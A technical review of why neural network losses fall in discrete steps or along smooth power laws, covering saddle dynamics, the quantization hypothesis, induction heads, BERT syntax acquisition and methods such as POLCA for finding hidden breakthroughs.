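The loss falls in distinct steps when a network has three features. With 1,000 features, the first few steps are still visible, but step k removes only about b/k of the remaining loss. The tenth step removes about 10 per cent of it and the hundredth about 1 per cent, so the later part of the curve is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes.

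In the last column, no feature switches on abruptly, yet the two curves for 1,000 features soon become almost identical. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a power law of this kind for a method with fixed features, where each component of the error decays exponentially. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) finds that the softmax function can make the loss fall like t^(−1/3) even when the data contain no power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares several such mechanisms and concludes that the shape of a learning curve does not reveal the learner's internal structure. A power-law loss is therefore not evidence for or against hidden steps.

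In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) studied a two-layer linear model on tasks of varying difficulty. On hard tasks, where lazy training gives an exponent β below 1, feature learning raises the exponent to 2β/(1+β), for example from 0.2 to 0.33. On easier tasks, the exponent stays the same. An unexpectedly steep curve can therefore suggest that features are changing, but it cannot show whether they change in steps.

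### Hidden steps and merged steps

Even if every feature rises abruptly, their total can be smooth for two reasons. The first is that the rises are short compared with the gaps between them, so the network still learns one feature at a time, but each drop in the loss is too small to notice. Splitting the loss by feature makes the steps visible again. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) attempts something similar for the individual tokens that a language model predicts.

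If each feature takes longer to learn than the gap between the start of one feature and the next, many features are partly learned at any moment. Splitting the loss by feature then gives overlapping S-shaped curves, and no checkpoint has one feature fully learned and the next not yet started.

The number of features determines whether the steps stay separate or merge into a smooth curve. Suppose each rise takes a fixed fraction w of the wait before it. The gap between features k and k + 1 is about a/k of the wait, so it shrinks relative to the rise as k grows, and the rises overlap from about feature a/w onward.

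As an earlier section showed, a mode of strength s in a two-layer linear network is half learned after a time of about (1/2s) ln(s/u₀), and its rise lasts 2.2/s. If the kth mode has strength 1/k, the time until it is half learned grows almost in proportion to k and its share of the loss is proportional to 1/k², much as in the table. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the first two modes are half learned at times 6.9 and 13.1, and their rises last 2.2 and 4.4. The tenth mode's rise lasts 22, during which four other modes become half learned. To keep the first 1,000 modes separate, u₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰.

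### The quantization hypothesis

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of discrete gains. They wanted to explain why average loss improves predictably as models grow, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They conjectured that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, called quanta, each either learned or not. They also conjectured that a well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first, and that the kth most useful quantum is needed to predict the data with a frequency that falls as k^(−(1+α)).

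If the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the derivation above applies with a = 1 + α and b = α. The loss then falls as t^(−α/(1+α)).

Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 tasks of very unequal frequency. Each task was to compute the parity of its own three bits out of 100, like the lone products in the section on staircase functions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the total loss fell roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism works when the data consist of separate tasks, each with its own plateau.

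The evidence from language was less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. If their hypothesis is right, predicting most tokens must require several quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a sum of several unseen steps can reproduce almost any gradual improvement.

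The predicted exponent for training time is also often too low, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). The paper instead proposes the Domino model, which assumes that learning n skills takes time proportional to n. This sets a = 1 and raises the exponent from α/(1+α) to α, or from 0.29 to 0.4 when α = 0.4. Both models treat skills as discrete and differ only in when the network learns them.

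### Neurons that a network learns one at a time

The 500 tasks were separate because each input indicated which task it belonged to. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a target whose parts all contribute to every answer. A student network learns from d-dimensional Gaussian inputs to imitate a teacher with P neurons. The teacher's neurons have input directions at right angles to one another, and the p-th neuron's strength falls as p^(−β), with β above 1/2. Their activation function is even and, for Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated with every constant or quadratic function of its input, as is the case for any multiple of z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Each neuron alone would therefore cause a long plateau under online SGD.

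For this polynomial, let x be the squared overlap between a student neuron's direction and a teacher direction of strength A. While x is small,

dx/dt ≈ 8Ax².

The overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron follows the same growth law as the competing neurons in modular addition. It stays close to its starting value of about 1/d for most of the time before it rises sharply. The student neuron grows in size only after its direction has settled. Once it has grown, the teacher neuron it matches no longer contributes to the remaining error, and the other student neurons stop moving toward that teacher neuron.

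Ren and colleagues proved that, as d grows, each transition becomes vanishingly short relative to the wait before it. Up to logarithmic factors, the student learns teacher neuron p at a time proportional to p^β, and learning it reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p^(−2β). The total loss therefore falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of neurons. The theorem covers online SGD that trains all the student's weights together, but with the size of each output weight tied to the size of that neuron's input weights.

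The steps remain separate in this theorem because P is at most a small power of d, so as d grows, the transitions shorten faster than the gaps between them. At ordinary sizes, the steps may overlap. With 2,048 inputs, about 1,000 student neurons and β = 0.8, the student neuron closest to a given teacher direction starts with a squared overlap of roughly 1/190. By the growth law, with a correction for saturation, its rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 7 per cent of the wait. From about the twelfth teacher neuron onward, the average gap to the next one is shorter than this rise.

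Ren and colleagues ran simulations with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher neurons and students of various widths, using gradient descent on the average loss over all possible inputs. They compared the lowest loss any student reached with a given amount of computation to the theory's prediction, a power law with an exponent of 1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of teacher neurons. This comparison tests the total loss, so it provides little evidence about how separate the individual transitions were.

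### Modes that merge into a continuous sweep

Martin and colleagues describe the opposite case. They had found separate steps in two-layer linear networks of fixed size as the initialization scale ρ goes to zero. They then let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, so that the target's singular values fill a continuous range, and took ρ to zero only afterwards.

As in small networks, by time s ln(1/ρ) the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2s), as long as it has enough hidden units. In a small network, the loss stays flat while this threshold is between the strengths of two modes. A large network has so many modes that the threshold is constantly passing new ones, so after the initial plateau the loss keeps falling unless there is a gap in the range of singular values. Lampinen and Ganguli described a similar progression in 2019 for networks whose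 starting weights were already aligned with the data.

Whether the loss falls in steps or along a smooth curve depends on which limit is taken first, small ρ or many modes. For any fixed number of modes with unequal strengths, a small enough ρ produces separate steps, but for any fixed ρ, adding enough modes in the same range of strengths removes them. A real network has a finite number of modes and a nonzero ρ, so its behavior depends on how ln(1/ρ) compares with the number of modes. In simulations with 24 inputs, the steps became sharper as Martin and colleagues reduced ρ. With 500 inputs and about 275 modes to learn, the loss approached the continuous curve.

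Crowding also affects the silent phase before the loss starts to fall. The exponentially fast alignment described earlier relies on a gap between the strongest modes and the rest. Without that gap, the alignment error is guaranteed only to shrink at least as fast as 1/t. Neighbouring modes separate last, so a broad band of modes could be easier to follow than any single mode.

The theorem requires whitened inputs, the special random start described earlier and nonzero singular values that stay above some positive minimum, so it excludes a power-law spectrum that continues down to zero. If the moving threshold still applied to strengths k^(−β), the loss would fall like t^(−(2β−1)/β), the same exponent that Ren and colleagues derived. Even a precise measurement of the exponent therefore could not distinguish their student, which learns one neuron at a time, from the linear network, which has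 infinitely many modes in progress at once.

### One equation for plateaus and power laws

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives both plateaus and power laws from a single equation that applies to several architectures. It treats a layer as a sum over units that can be swapped without changing the output. If the units depend smoothly on their weights and the weights are small, the leading term of the output is usually quadratic in the weights. The architecture affects only the coefficients of this term.

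Training then depends on one matrix, M, which sums the products of each unit's weights over all the units. For suitable data, M has fixed directions, and their strengths follow the equations for competing species that Berthier found in diagonal linear networks. If the features do not compete, the strength z of each one obeys

dz/dt = z(r − Cz)

where r is its growth rate and C limits its final size. This is the S-shaped curve of a two-layer linear network, with a wait of about (1/r) ln(1/ε), where ε is the initialization scale. A few features with different growth rates therefore give plateaus when ε is small. When there are infinitely many, with growth rates that fall like k^(−a) and shares of the loss that fall like k^(−(1+b)), the loss follows the power law t^(−b/a) once time is measured in units of ln(1/ε).

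Ziyin and colleagues trained small perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention models alongside their quadratic approximations. When the starting weights had a typical size of 0.01, the approximations followed the originals almost exactly under gradient descent, momentum and Adam, but at 0.2 they visibly failed.

To test the power law, Ziyin and colleagues gave a network of tanh units cosine waves as inputs and built the required power-law strengths into the network and its target. The loss fell with the predicted exponent. A standard tanh network trained on the raw input showed no power law. They therefore list the power-law spectrum as an assumption and leave open whether realistic data and architectures produce one.

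The theory also excludes ReLU units and does not cover some plateaus in the experiments, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to higher-order terms. These terms matter for attention because the query and key weights appear only at fourth order, so in the quadratic term an ordinary attention head averages its tokens. The equation can therefore describe how such a head starts to contribute, but not the later stages in which heads acquire their attention patterns.

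### Features that share neurons

All these theories give each feature its own direction in the network. Language models have to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the loss depends on model width and found strong superposition in four families of open language models. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how superposition affects the course of training.

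The toy model has 1,024 input features, some much more common than others, and is trained to multiply each by a fixed number. Without superposition, the network has 1,024 dimensions, one for each feature, and learns the common features first. The exponent depends on how quickly the features become rarer and less important, which agrees with the derivation above. If the frequency of the kth most common feature is proportional to k^(−1.1) and all features are equally important, the exponent is only 0.09.

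Chen and colleagues created superposition by compressing the features into as few as 32 dimensions with a fixed random projection, then trained a matrix in the compressed space. The exponent in the middle of training was now close to 1 for all the frequencies and importances they tried. The projection mixes common and rare features, so each trainable weight receives a signal from both, and the errors on all features fall together. In one comparison at time 1,000, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features and very little of the rest, while the compressed network was learning all 1,024 in parallel, so splitting its loss by feature would reveal no sequence of steps.

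The exponent of 1 has no explanation yet. A simplified linear analysis suggests why the features learn at similar rates, but the exponent is 1 only when the network also has a trainable bias and a ReLU at its output. The network without superposition had neither, so the two networks differ in more than whether features share dimensions. The faster progress is also temporary, because the compressed network eventually reaches a minimum loss that depends on its width.

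The network without superposition also differs from the others in this section because it has only one trained layer. Its features approach their targets exponentially from the start, with no saddle to escape. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can change gradual learning from sequential to parallel. Chen and colleagues did not test whether superposition would also remove the plateaus of a network that starts near a saddle.

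## Vision and language networks trained under ordinary conditions

Theorists can list the saddles in a solvable model and check that training passes close to them. Nobody can do this for a working image or language model, so the evidence there is indirect. A plateau followed by a drop in the loss is weak evidence, because many other processes can produce the same curve. The same caution applies to *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which likens the long plateau and sudden jump of grokking to saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Stronger evidence would be a gradient that almost vanishes during the plateau while the loss still curves downward in some direction, or a plateau that lengthens by the predicted amount when training starts closer to the suspected saddle. The studies that come closest to such a test use image networks.

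### Image networks that learn one dimension at a time

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels. In one common method, the network turns two random crops of the same photograph into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The two embeddings should agree, but their entries should not all carry the same information. The Barlow Twins loss captures both aims using a matrix C of correlations between the entries of the first embedding and those of the second. The loss is smallest when C has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

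Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified version of this problem for a linear network with a single layer. Each direction in the data has a strength γ and a matching eigenvalue λ of C, which is 0 before the network learns the direction and 1 afterwards. For a suitable start,

dλ/dt = 8γλ(1 − λ)

and each direction lowers the loss by 1 once the network has learned it. This is the S-shaped curve of a two-layer linear network, although this network has only one layer. The saddle comes from the loss, which compares the network's output with itself, so that the weights enter C twice. Simon and colleagues also derived, without a formal proof, that a small random start leads to the same curves.

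They then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on photographs with Barlow Twins and two related losses, SimCLR and VICReg. To make the steps easier to see, they used smaller initial weights and changed some other settings.

| Loss | Starting weights multiplied by | Other main changes | Steps at standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.093 | All entries of C count equally, and no normalisation before the loss | In the eigenvalues, a few at a time |
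| SimCLR | 0.087 | Learning rate cut from 0.5 to 0.01 | In the eigenvalues and the loss |
| VICReg | 0.133 | Learning rate cut from 0.5 to 0.25 | In the eigenvalues, a few at a time |

With the changed settings, the embeddings gained one dimension at a time in clear steps, and the hidden layers showed steps at the same times. The networks trained more slowly and ended a few percentage points less accurate. With standard settings, most eigenvalues were either small or large, and eigenvalues moved from the small group to the large one during training. The embeddings had 512 entries for Barlow Twins and 128 for VICReg, so a single new dimension had little effect on the loss. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

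Starting weights about a tenth of the usual size are a modest change compared with the 10⁻¹⁰ or less used in some simulations of diagonal networks. Monitoring the eigenvalues is also practical because it requires only the network's outputs on a sample of images. The saddles, however, are a feature of the linear model. Simon and colleagues observed the predicted growth in rank in ResNet-50, but they did not measure the gradient or the curvature between steps. Predictions based on the network's initial features also agreed poorly with what it learned.

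### Stronger feature learning

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) kept the usual starting weights and divided the network's output by a number γ (unrelated to the γ above). When γ is large, the weights must grow a lot before the output can match its target. If the output is a product of L layers, dividing it by γ has much the same effect as making every starting weight γ^(1/L) times smaller. For four layers, the most extreme value in the study, γ = 10⁵, corresponds to starting weights about 18 times smaller than usual.

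The study covered fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, mostly trained by SGD. It varied γ, which is usually 1, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. At large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. At very large γ, it often fell in several steps. For a vision transformer trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the loss plateaued twice more after its first drop.

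A model with one repeated weight predicts that, at a fixed learning rate, the length of the first plateau should be proportional to γ. When Atanasov and colleagues rescaled time accordingly, the first drops in loss lined up across networks with different γ. This is good evidence that the first plateau is a slow escape from a saddle near the starting point. They reported no comparable test for the later plateaus, which could also be caused by saddles.

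Given enough time and a suitable learning rate, networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1. But at the most extreme values of γ, training ended before the network had left the first plateau.

During that plateau, the activity of the last hidden layer became more closely aligned with the correct labels, as in silent alignment. The increase was slight in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. It also depended on how the researchers normalised the alignment measure, and with some choices alignment sometimes dipped before the loss fell. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose as the loss dropped, so it gave less advance warning than alignment did.

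These results may not carry over to language models trained with Adam, which takes steps of roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size. In the two-weight problem with s = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 690 steps to raise both weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, while an optimizer with a fixed step size of 0.01 needs about 10. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that Adam leaves the initial saddle quickly and that silent alignment does not occur. Their argument assumes that the gradient's direction is reliable, which may not be true when the signal is weak relative to the noise. The small transformers in an earlier section did pause at partial solutions when trained with Adam.

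### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". To do this, it needs another attention head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head uses this information to find what followed the earlier "Mrs".

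*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

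After the induction heads formed, the models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice. This mistake is expected, because induction heads predict that a word will be followed by whatever followed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that induction heads could form at the same time as in-context learning appears without causing it. Olsson and colleagues tested for causation by changing when the heads could form. They let each attention head mix the previous token's key into the current one, so that an induction head needed only one layer instead of two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

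Saddle theory would predict this result because the modified circuit has fewer parts that must grow together, but so would any other explanation in which the two-layer circuit is hard to find. Olsson and colleagues did not look for a saddle, and the loss was already falling before the window. Their experiments show an abrupt change that adds a new computation, with the strongest causal evidence in small models. They measured large models at only 15 points in training and did not remove heads from them, and they acknowledge that some other change might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

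### Syntax in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random starts and tracked two measures of grammar. The internal measure was how often the model's attention heads linked a word to its correct grammatical partner, such as a verb to its object. The external measure was how often the model scored a grammatical sentence higher than a similar ungrammatical one.

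In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention links appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. The model's grammatical judgements then began to improve sharply while the loss was still falling. Someone monitoring the attention heads would therefore have had some warning of the new ability.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the second change depended on the first by penalizing attention between grammatically linked words. With the penalty in place throughout training, neither change clearly occurred, and the model ended with a higher loss. This supports a dependence like that in a staircase function, although the penalty also makes it harder for the model to use the linked words at all. Across ordinary runs with different random starts, models with more attention between linked words did not have better grammar.

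Models that received the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps did better at step 100,000 than ordinary ones, though the advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, when the suppressed model was improving rapidly by some other method, the final model was worse. The attention structure thus seems to compete with another way of lowering the loss.

These results do not identify a saddle. Chen and colleagues located each change by finding the point where the slope of a curve increases most. Every curve has such a point, even a smooth one, so the evidence for abruptness comes from the height and steepness of the change. A simple chain of saddles, each adding a part to the last, also would not predict the competition between methods.

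### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a model. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains reported when comparing language models of different sizes came from all-or-nothing scores, an argument that Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise. It applies equally to a single model during training. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the score changes as follows:

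| Accuracy on each token | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Steady progress on individual tokens then looks like a long plateau followed by a jump.

A logarithmic time axis can have a similar effect. A quantity that grows as 1 − e^(−t) rises fastest at the start, so it has no initial plateau. Plotted on a logarithmic axis from t = 0.001 to t = 1,000, it stays below 10 per cent for the first third of the axis and then climbs to 90 per cent within about a fifth of the axis. Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a slow rise look like a jump, because there are no measurements in between.

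Hong and Hong looked for transitions on an ordinary time axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and reported a transition in the words it produced that was not visible in the loss. Some of their measures may still exaggerate the transition. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the number of correct words can jump while accuracy on single characters improves steadily.

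The induction-head result withstands these objections fairly well. The loss has no threshold, and the window is short on both logarithmic and linear axes, since the number of training tokens only doubles during it and, for large models, it covers one or two per cent of training. The remaining weakness is that the large models have few checkpoints. In BERT, Chen and colleagues still found the abrupt changes when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, and when they plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

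### POLCA: looking for steps under a smooth curve

Since many small steps can add up to a smooth total, researchers have to split the loss to find them. Splitting it by token helps only if each token depends on a single skill, and Michaud and colleagues identified tokens that combine several. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split it a second time, by the direction in which the weights move. Their method, POLCA, works as follows:

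1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most strongly, and keep it if it is at right angles to the earlier ones. (The calculation enforces this.)
2. Between each pair of checkpoints, measure how far the weights moved along each direction.
3. For each token, multiply this movement by the slope of that token's loss in the same direction, and add a small correction for curvature. The result is the share of the token's change in loss due to that direction.
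4. Add up these shares over time, which gives one curve per token and direction.
5. Discard directions that raise the average loss over training. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose curves rise.
6. Group tokens with similar curves, separately for each direction, and look for groups that change late in training, when the total loss is flat.

For example, suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where a token's loss has slope −2, and 0.15 along another, where the slope is 1. The first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by +0.15, so the loss falls by only 0.05, which hides the two larger changes.

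Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether they could identify the skill of carrying a 1 to the next digit from the groups. The total loss was nearly flat after step 1,000, so they counted a group's change as a hidden breakthrough if it came later. The table compares several ways of splitting the loss. Its middle column gives the highest share of digits requiring a carry in any group.

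| How the loss was split | Highest share of carries | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By token only | 51 per cent | 0 per cent |
| By token and individual weight | 79 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| By token and random direction | 90 per cent | 3.1 per cent |
| By token and high-curvature direction (POLCA) | 97 per cent | 35.5 per cent |

The splitting clearly reveals a skill that the tokens' own loss curves hide. It is less certain that the model learned that skill suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues located each change with nearly the same formula as Chen and colleagues, and this formula returns a point even for a smooth curve. As written, it also marks the end of a drop in the loss rather than the start, because the slope increases most there. The figure of 35.5 per cent therefore describes when the groups changed. Only the plotted curves show how suddenly they changed,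 and some of them show sharp late changes.

A search through 50 directions and many groups of tokens will find some striking curves by chance. POLCA increases this risk by keeping only falling curves, which meant discarding an average of 47 per cent of the tokens for each direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the type of direction and the grouping settings that worked best on this same task.

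The random directions are a useful check because they went through the same grouping and rarely produced late changes. But a random direction among 9 million captures almost none of the weights' movement, so we can't tell from the comparison what POLCA would find along high-curvature directions if all learning were gradual. A stricter test would be to apply the whole procedure to a network known to learn smoothly, or to check whether the same groups change at the same time in a second training run.

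Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve changed abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Along another direction, the model improved on one group of noun phrases while getting worse on a similar group, so some of the hidden changes may be trade-offs between skills. They compared the directions with random ones only for the arithmetic model.

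POLCA follows the directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues, along which the loss rises most steeply to either side. It was not designed to find saddles, which a network leaves along a direction in which the loss curves downward. It also needs many closely spaced checkpoints and repeated Hessian calculations, which Kangaslahti and colleagues expect to be difficult for larger models. A Bayesian approach instead measures the complexity of each solution from the shape of the loss around it. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that this complexity rose in steps as a network learned a small maze-like task, but they describe the link to transformers trained by SGD as conjectural.

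### Circuits and features across checkpoints

Several developers now publish intermediate checkpoints of their language models, so researchers can follow known circuits through much longer training runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) traced induction circuits in three models with about a billion parameters. The circuit had reached two thirds of its final size after about 1 per cent of training, which agrees with the early window that Olsson and colleagues found. However, its heads kept changing, and the early circuit overlapped the final one by only about a third. In one model, the selectivity scores of the two most selective induction heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less.

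Many of the later additions were heads whose scores stayed near the cut-off of 50 before crossing it. Each crossing adds one head to the circuit's count, even if the head has hardly changed. So the core of the circuit forms early and fast, while some of its later growth is a threshold effect. An auditor who identified the circuit only at 1 per cent of training would have the wrong list of heads.

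Published checkpoints are often too far apart to time a change. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, and five of the 7-billion-parameter version. The prompts paired examples with labels, some of which appeared twice and others only once. At the first checkpoint, both models could already copy a repeated label. The smaller model later learned to withhold labels that had appeared only once. It gave such a label on 60 per cent of the relevant prompts after 315 billion tokens and on 13 per cent after 839 billion. Only the larger model learned to retrieve the right label when it had appeared only once, and this was the last of these abilities it learned.

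This establishes an order, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how fast the change happened. Those two checkpoints are 524 billion tokens apart, about 200 times the length of the window in which induction heads formed, so the change could have been a jump or a slow decline over most of that period.

Tracking features that nobody has named in advance is harder still. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, in the small model Pythia-160M, a dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint failed on early ones. A feature that seems to be missing early in training may therefore be present in a form that the dictionary cannot represent. Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint avoids this problem but does not show which features in one checkpoint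 correspond to those in the next.

One remedy is to train a single dictionary on several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives each checkpoint its own encoder and decoder weights but makes all the checkpoints share one set of features. The strength of a feature's decoder weights at each checkpoint then indicates when the model uses it. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead matches features by the inputs that activate them, at seven checkpoints in the training of two Pythia models. With so few checkpoints, researchers can tell which two a feature appeared between, but they would need many more from that interval to tell whether it appeared suddenly.

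## What the cases share and when the stages disappear

The earlier cases involved different parts of a network (modes, coefficients, neurons, attention heads) and used different mathematics. Zhang and colleagues give the most general account so far of what these cases share. They study several architectures, treating a layer as a sum over interchangeable units and measuring a solution's complexity by its effective width, the smallest number of units that could compute it. On each plateau, the network computes something a narrower network could compute, and each drop in the loss adds one or a few effective units.

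### Why a small network's solution reappears in a larger one

Take a network with one hidden neuron, which computes vσ(ux), and suppose training has brought it to the best u and v available. Write e for the error on an example. The slopes of the loss are zero, so

average of e·σ(ux) = 0

average of e·v·xσ′(ux) = 0.

A network with two neurons has the same output as before, and so the same errors, if both neurons have the input weight u and their output weights are 0.3v and 0.7v. The slope for each output weight is still proportional to the first average, which is zero. The slopes for the input weights are proportional to 0.3 and 0.7 times the second average, so they are also zero. The two-neuron network is therefore at a stationary point, even if different weights would fit the data much better. Any other split of v, such as 2v and −v, also works, so these points form a line. This is the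 theorem of Fukumizu and Amari mentioned in the first section.

They also found a simpler construction. If σ(0) = 0, the new neuron's input and output weights can both be zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero.

Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to convolutional kernels, attention heads and deep networks, and described two more ways to add a neuron. With ReLU, the new neuron's input weights can be any positive multiple of an existing neuron's, and with linear units, they can be a mixture of several existing units' weights. In their simulations, training visited points with silent, proportional or mixed units, and none that required exact copies. If a deep linear network could still lower the loss, such points are always saddles. In other architectures, they are saddles under mild conditions, but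 some could be local minima, where training would stop.

### Paths between the stationary points

Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. The network then behaves as if it had one fewer unit, because a single unit with twice the output weight could replace the pair. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow preserves the relationships of this kind listed in the table.

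| Type of unit | Relationship that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|
| Any | Two units have equal weights |
| Outputs zero when its input weights are zero | All of a unit's weights are zero |
| Output scales with its input weights, as in ReLU | Two units have proportional weights |
| Linear in its input weights | One unit's weights are a weighted sum of other units' weights |

Each relationship defines an invariant manifold and lowers the effective width by one. Suppose the network is at a saddle with an effective width of one, and a small perturbation breaks exactly one of these relationships. The effective width rises to two, and the remaining relationships keep it there. If the weights converge, they converge to a point that a two-unit network could also reach, which may be the next saddle.

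This shows that suitable paths exist, but a random initialization satisfies none of the relationships exactly, so something else must keep training close to the manifolds.

### Data directions and starting sizes

Zhang and colleagues found two such reasons, depending on how a unit's output varies with its own input weights when these are small.

If the output is linear in the input weights, differences in strength between the data's modes separate the stages. Near the saddle at zero, weights grow exponentially along every mode, and fastest along the strongest. If the weights start at size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, then when the weights along the first mode reach a size of about 1, those along the second have a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.001 and strengths 3 and 1, this is 0.01, so the weights are almost rank one and close to a manifold of effective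 width one. With strengths 1.1 and 1, it is 0.53, and the stages are nearly indistinct.

If the output is quadratic in the input weights, as with squared neurons and linear attention with separate keys and queries, differences in the units' starting sizes separate the stages. A unit that starts slightly larger outgrows the others, as described in the section on modular addition, and they are still tiny when it reaches full size.

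The two mechanisms produce different weight structures. In the linear case, every unit takes part in the new component, so the weights are low-rank and no single unit represents the component. In the quadratic case, one unit grows while the rest stay near zero, so the weights are sparse and the new component can be found by examining individual units.

The same reasoning suggests that other units can be analyzed by expanding the output in powers of the input weights and finding the lowest power with a nonzero effect. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that cubic and higher powers separate units even more strongly than quadratic ones. They also conjecture that ReLU neurons, which are linear on each side of zero, separate by direction.

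### Tests of the account

Extra heads shorten the plateaus in linear attention, as the section on attention models described. Extra units should make little difference to a linear network because its stages come from the data, and simulations confirmed this prediction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the data with a task that had three modes whose strengths followed a power law. When they reduced the exponent, the plateaus became shorter in both architectures.

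They also trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped twice, in both linear and ReLU networks. Each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer, and the third singular value stayed near zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. These results on real images match the theory well, although the task had only two outputs and the starting weights were far smaller than usual.

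Changing the training data can also change the spacing of the stages. In the linear attention task, Gangavarapu and colleagues found that the drops came at more even intervals when they trained the network on more of the examples it normally learned late.

### Two conditions, and cases that fail them

According to Zhang and colleagues, saddle-to-saddle training depends on two conditions:

1. The weights start close to an invariant manifold whose effective width is too small for the task.
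2. When the weights leave a saddle, they stay close to a manifold with only a few more effective units.

Large random weights do not meet the condition on the starting point, because they are almost certainly far from every such manifold. The condition also fails when one unit can solve the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output or linear attention with merged keys and queries. These networks have at most one plateau, at zero.

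A linear network does not meet the condition on leaving a saddle when its modes are equally strong. All the modes grow together, so the network goes straight from an effective width of zero to the full width the task needs.

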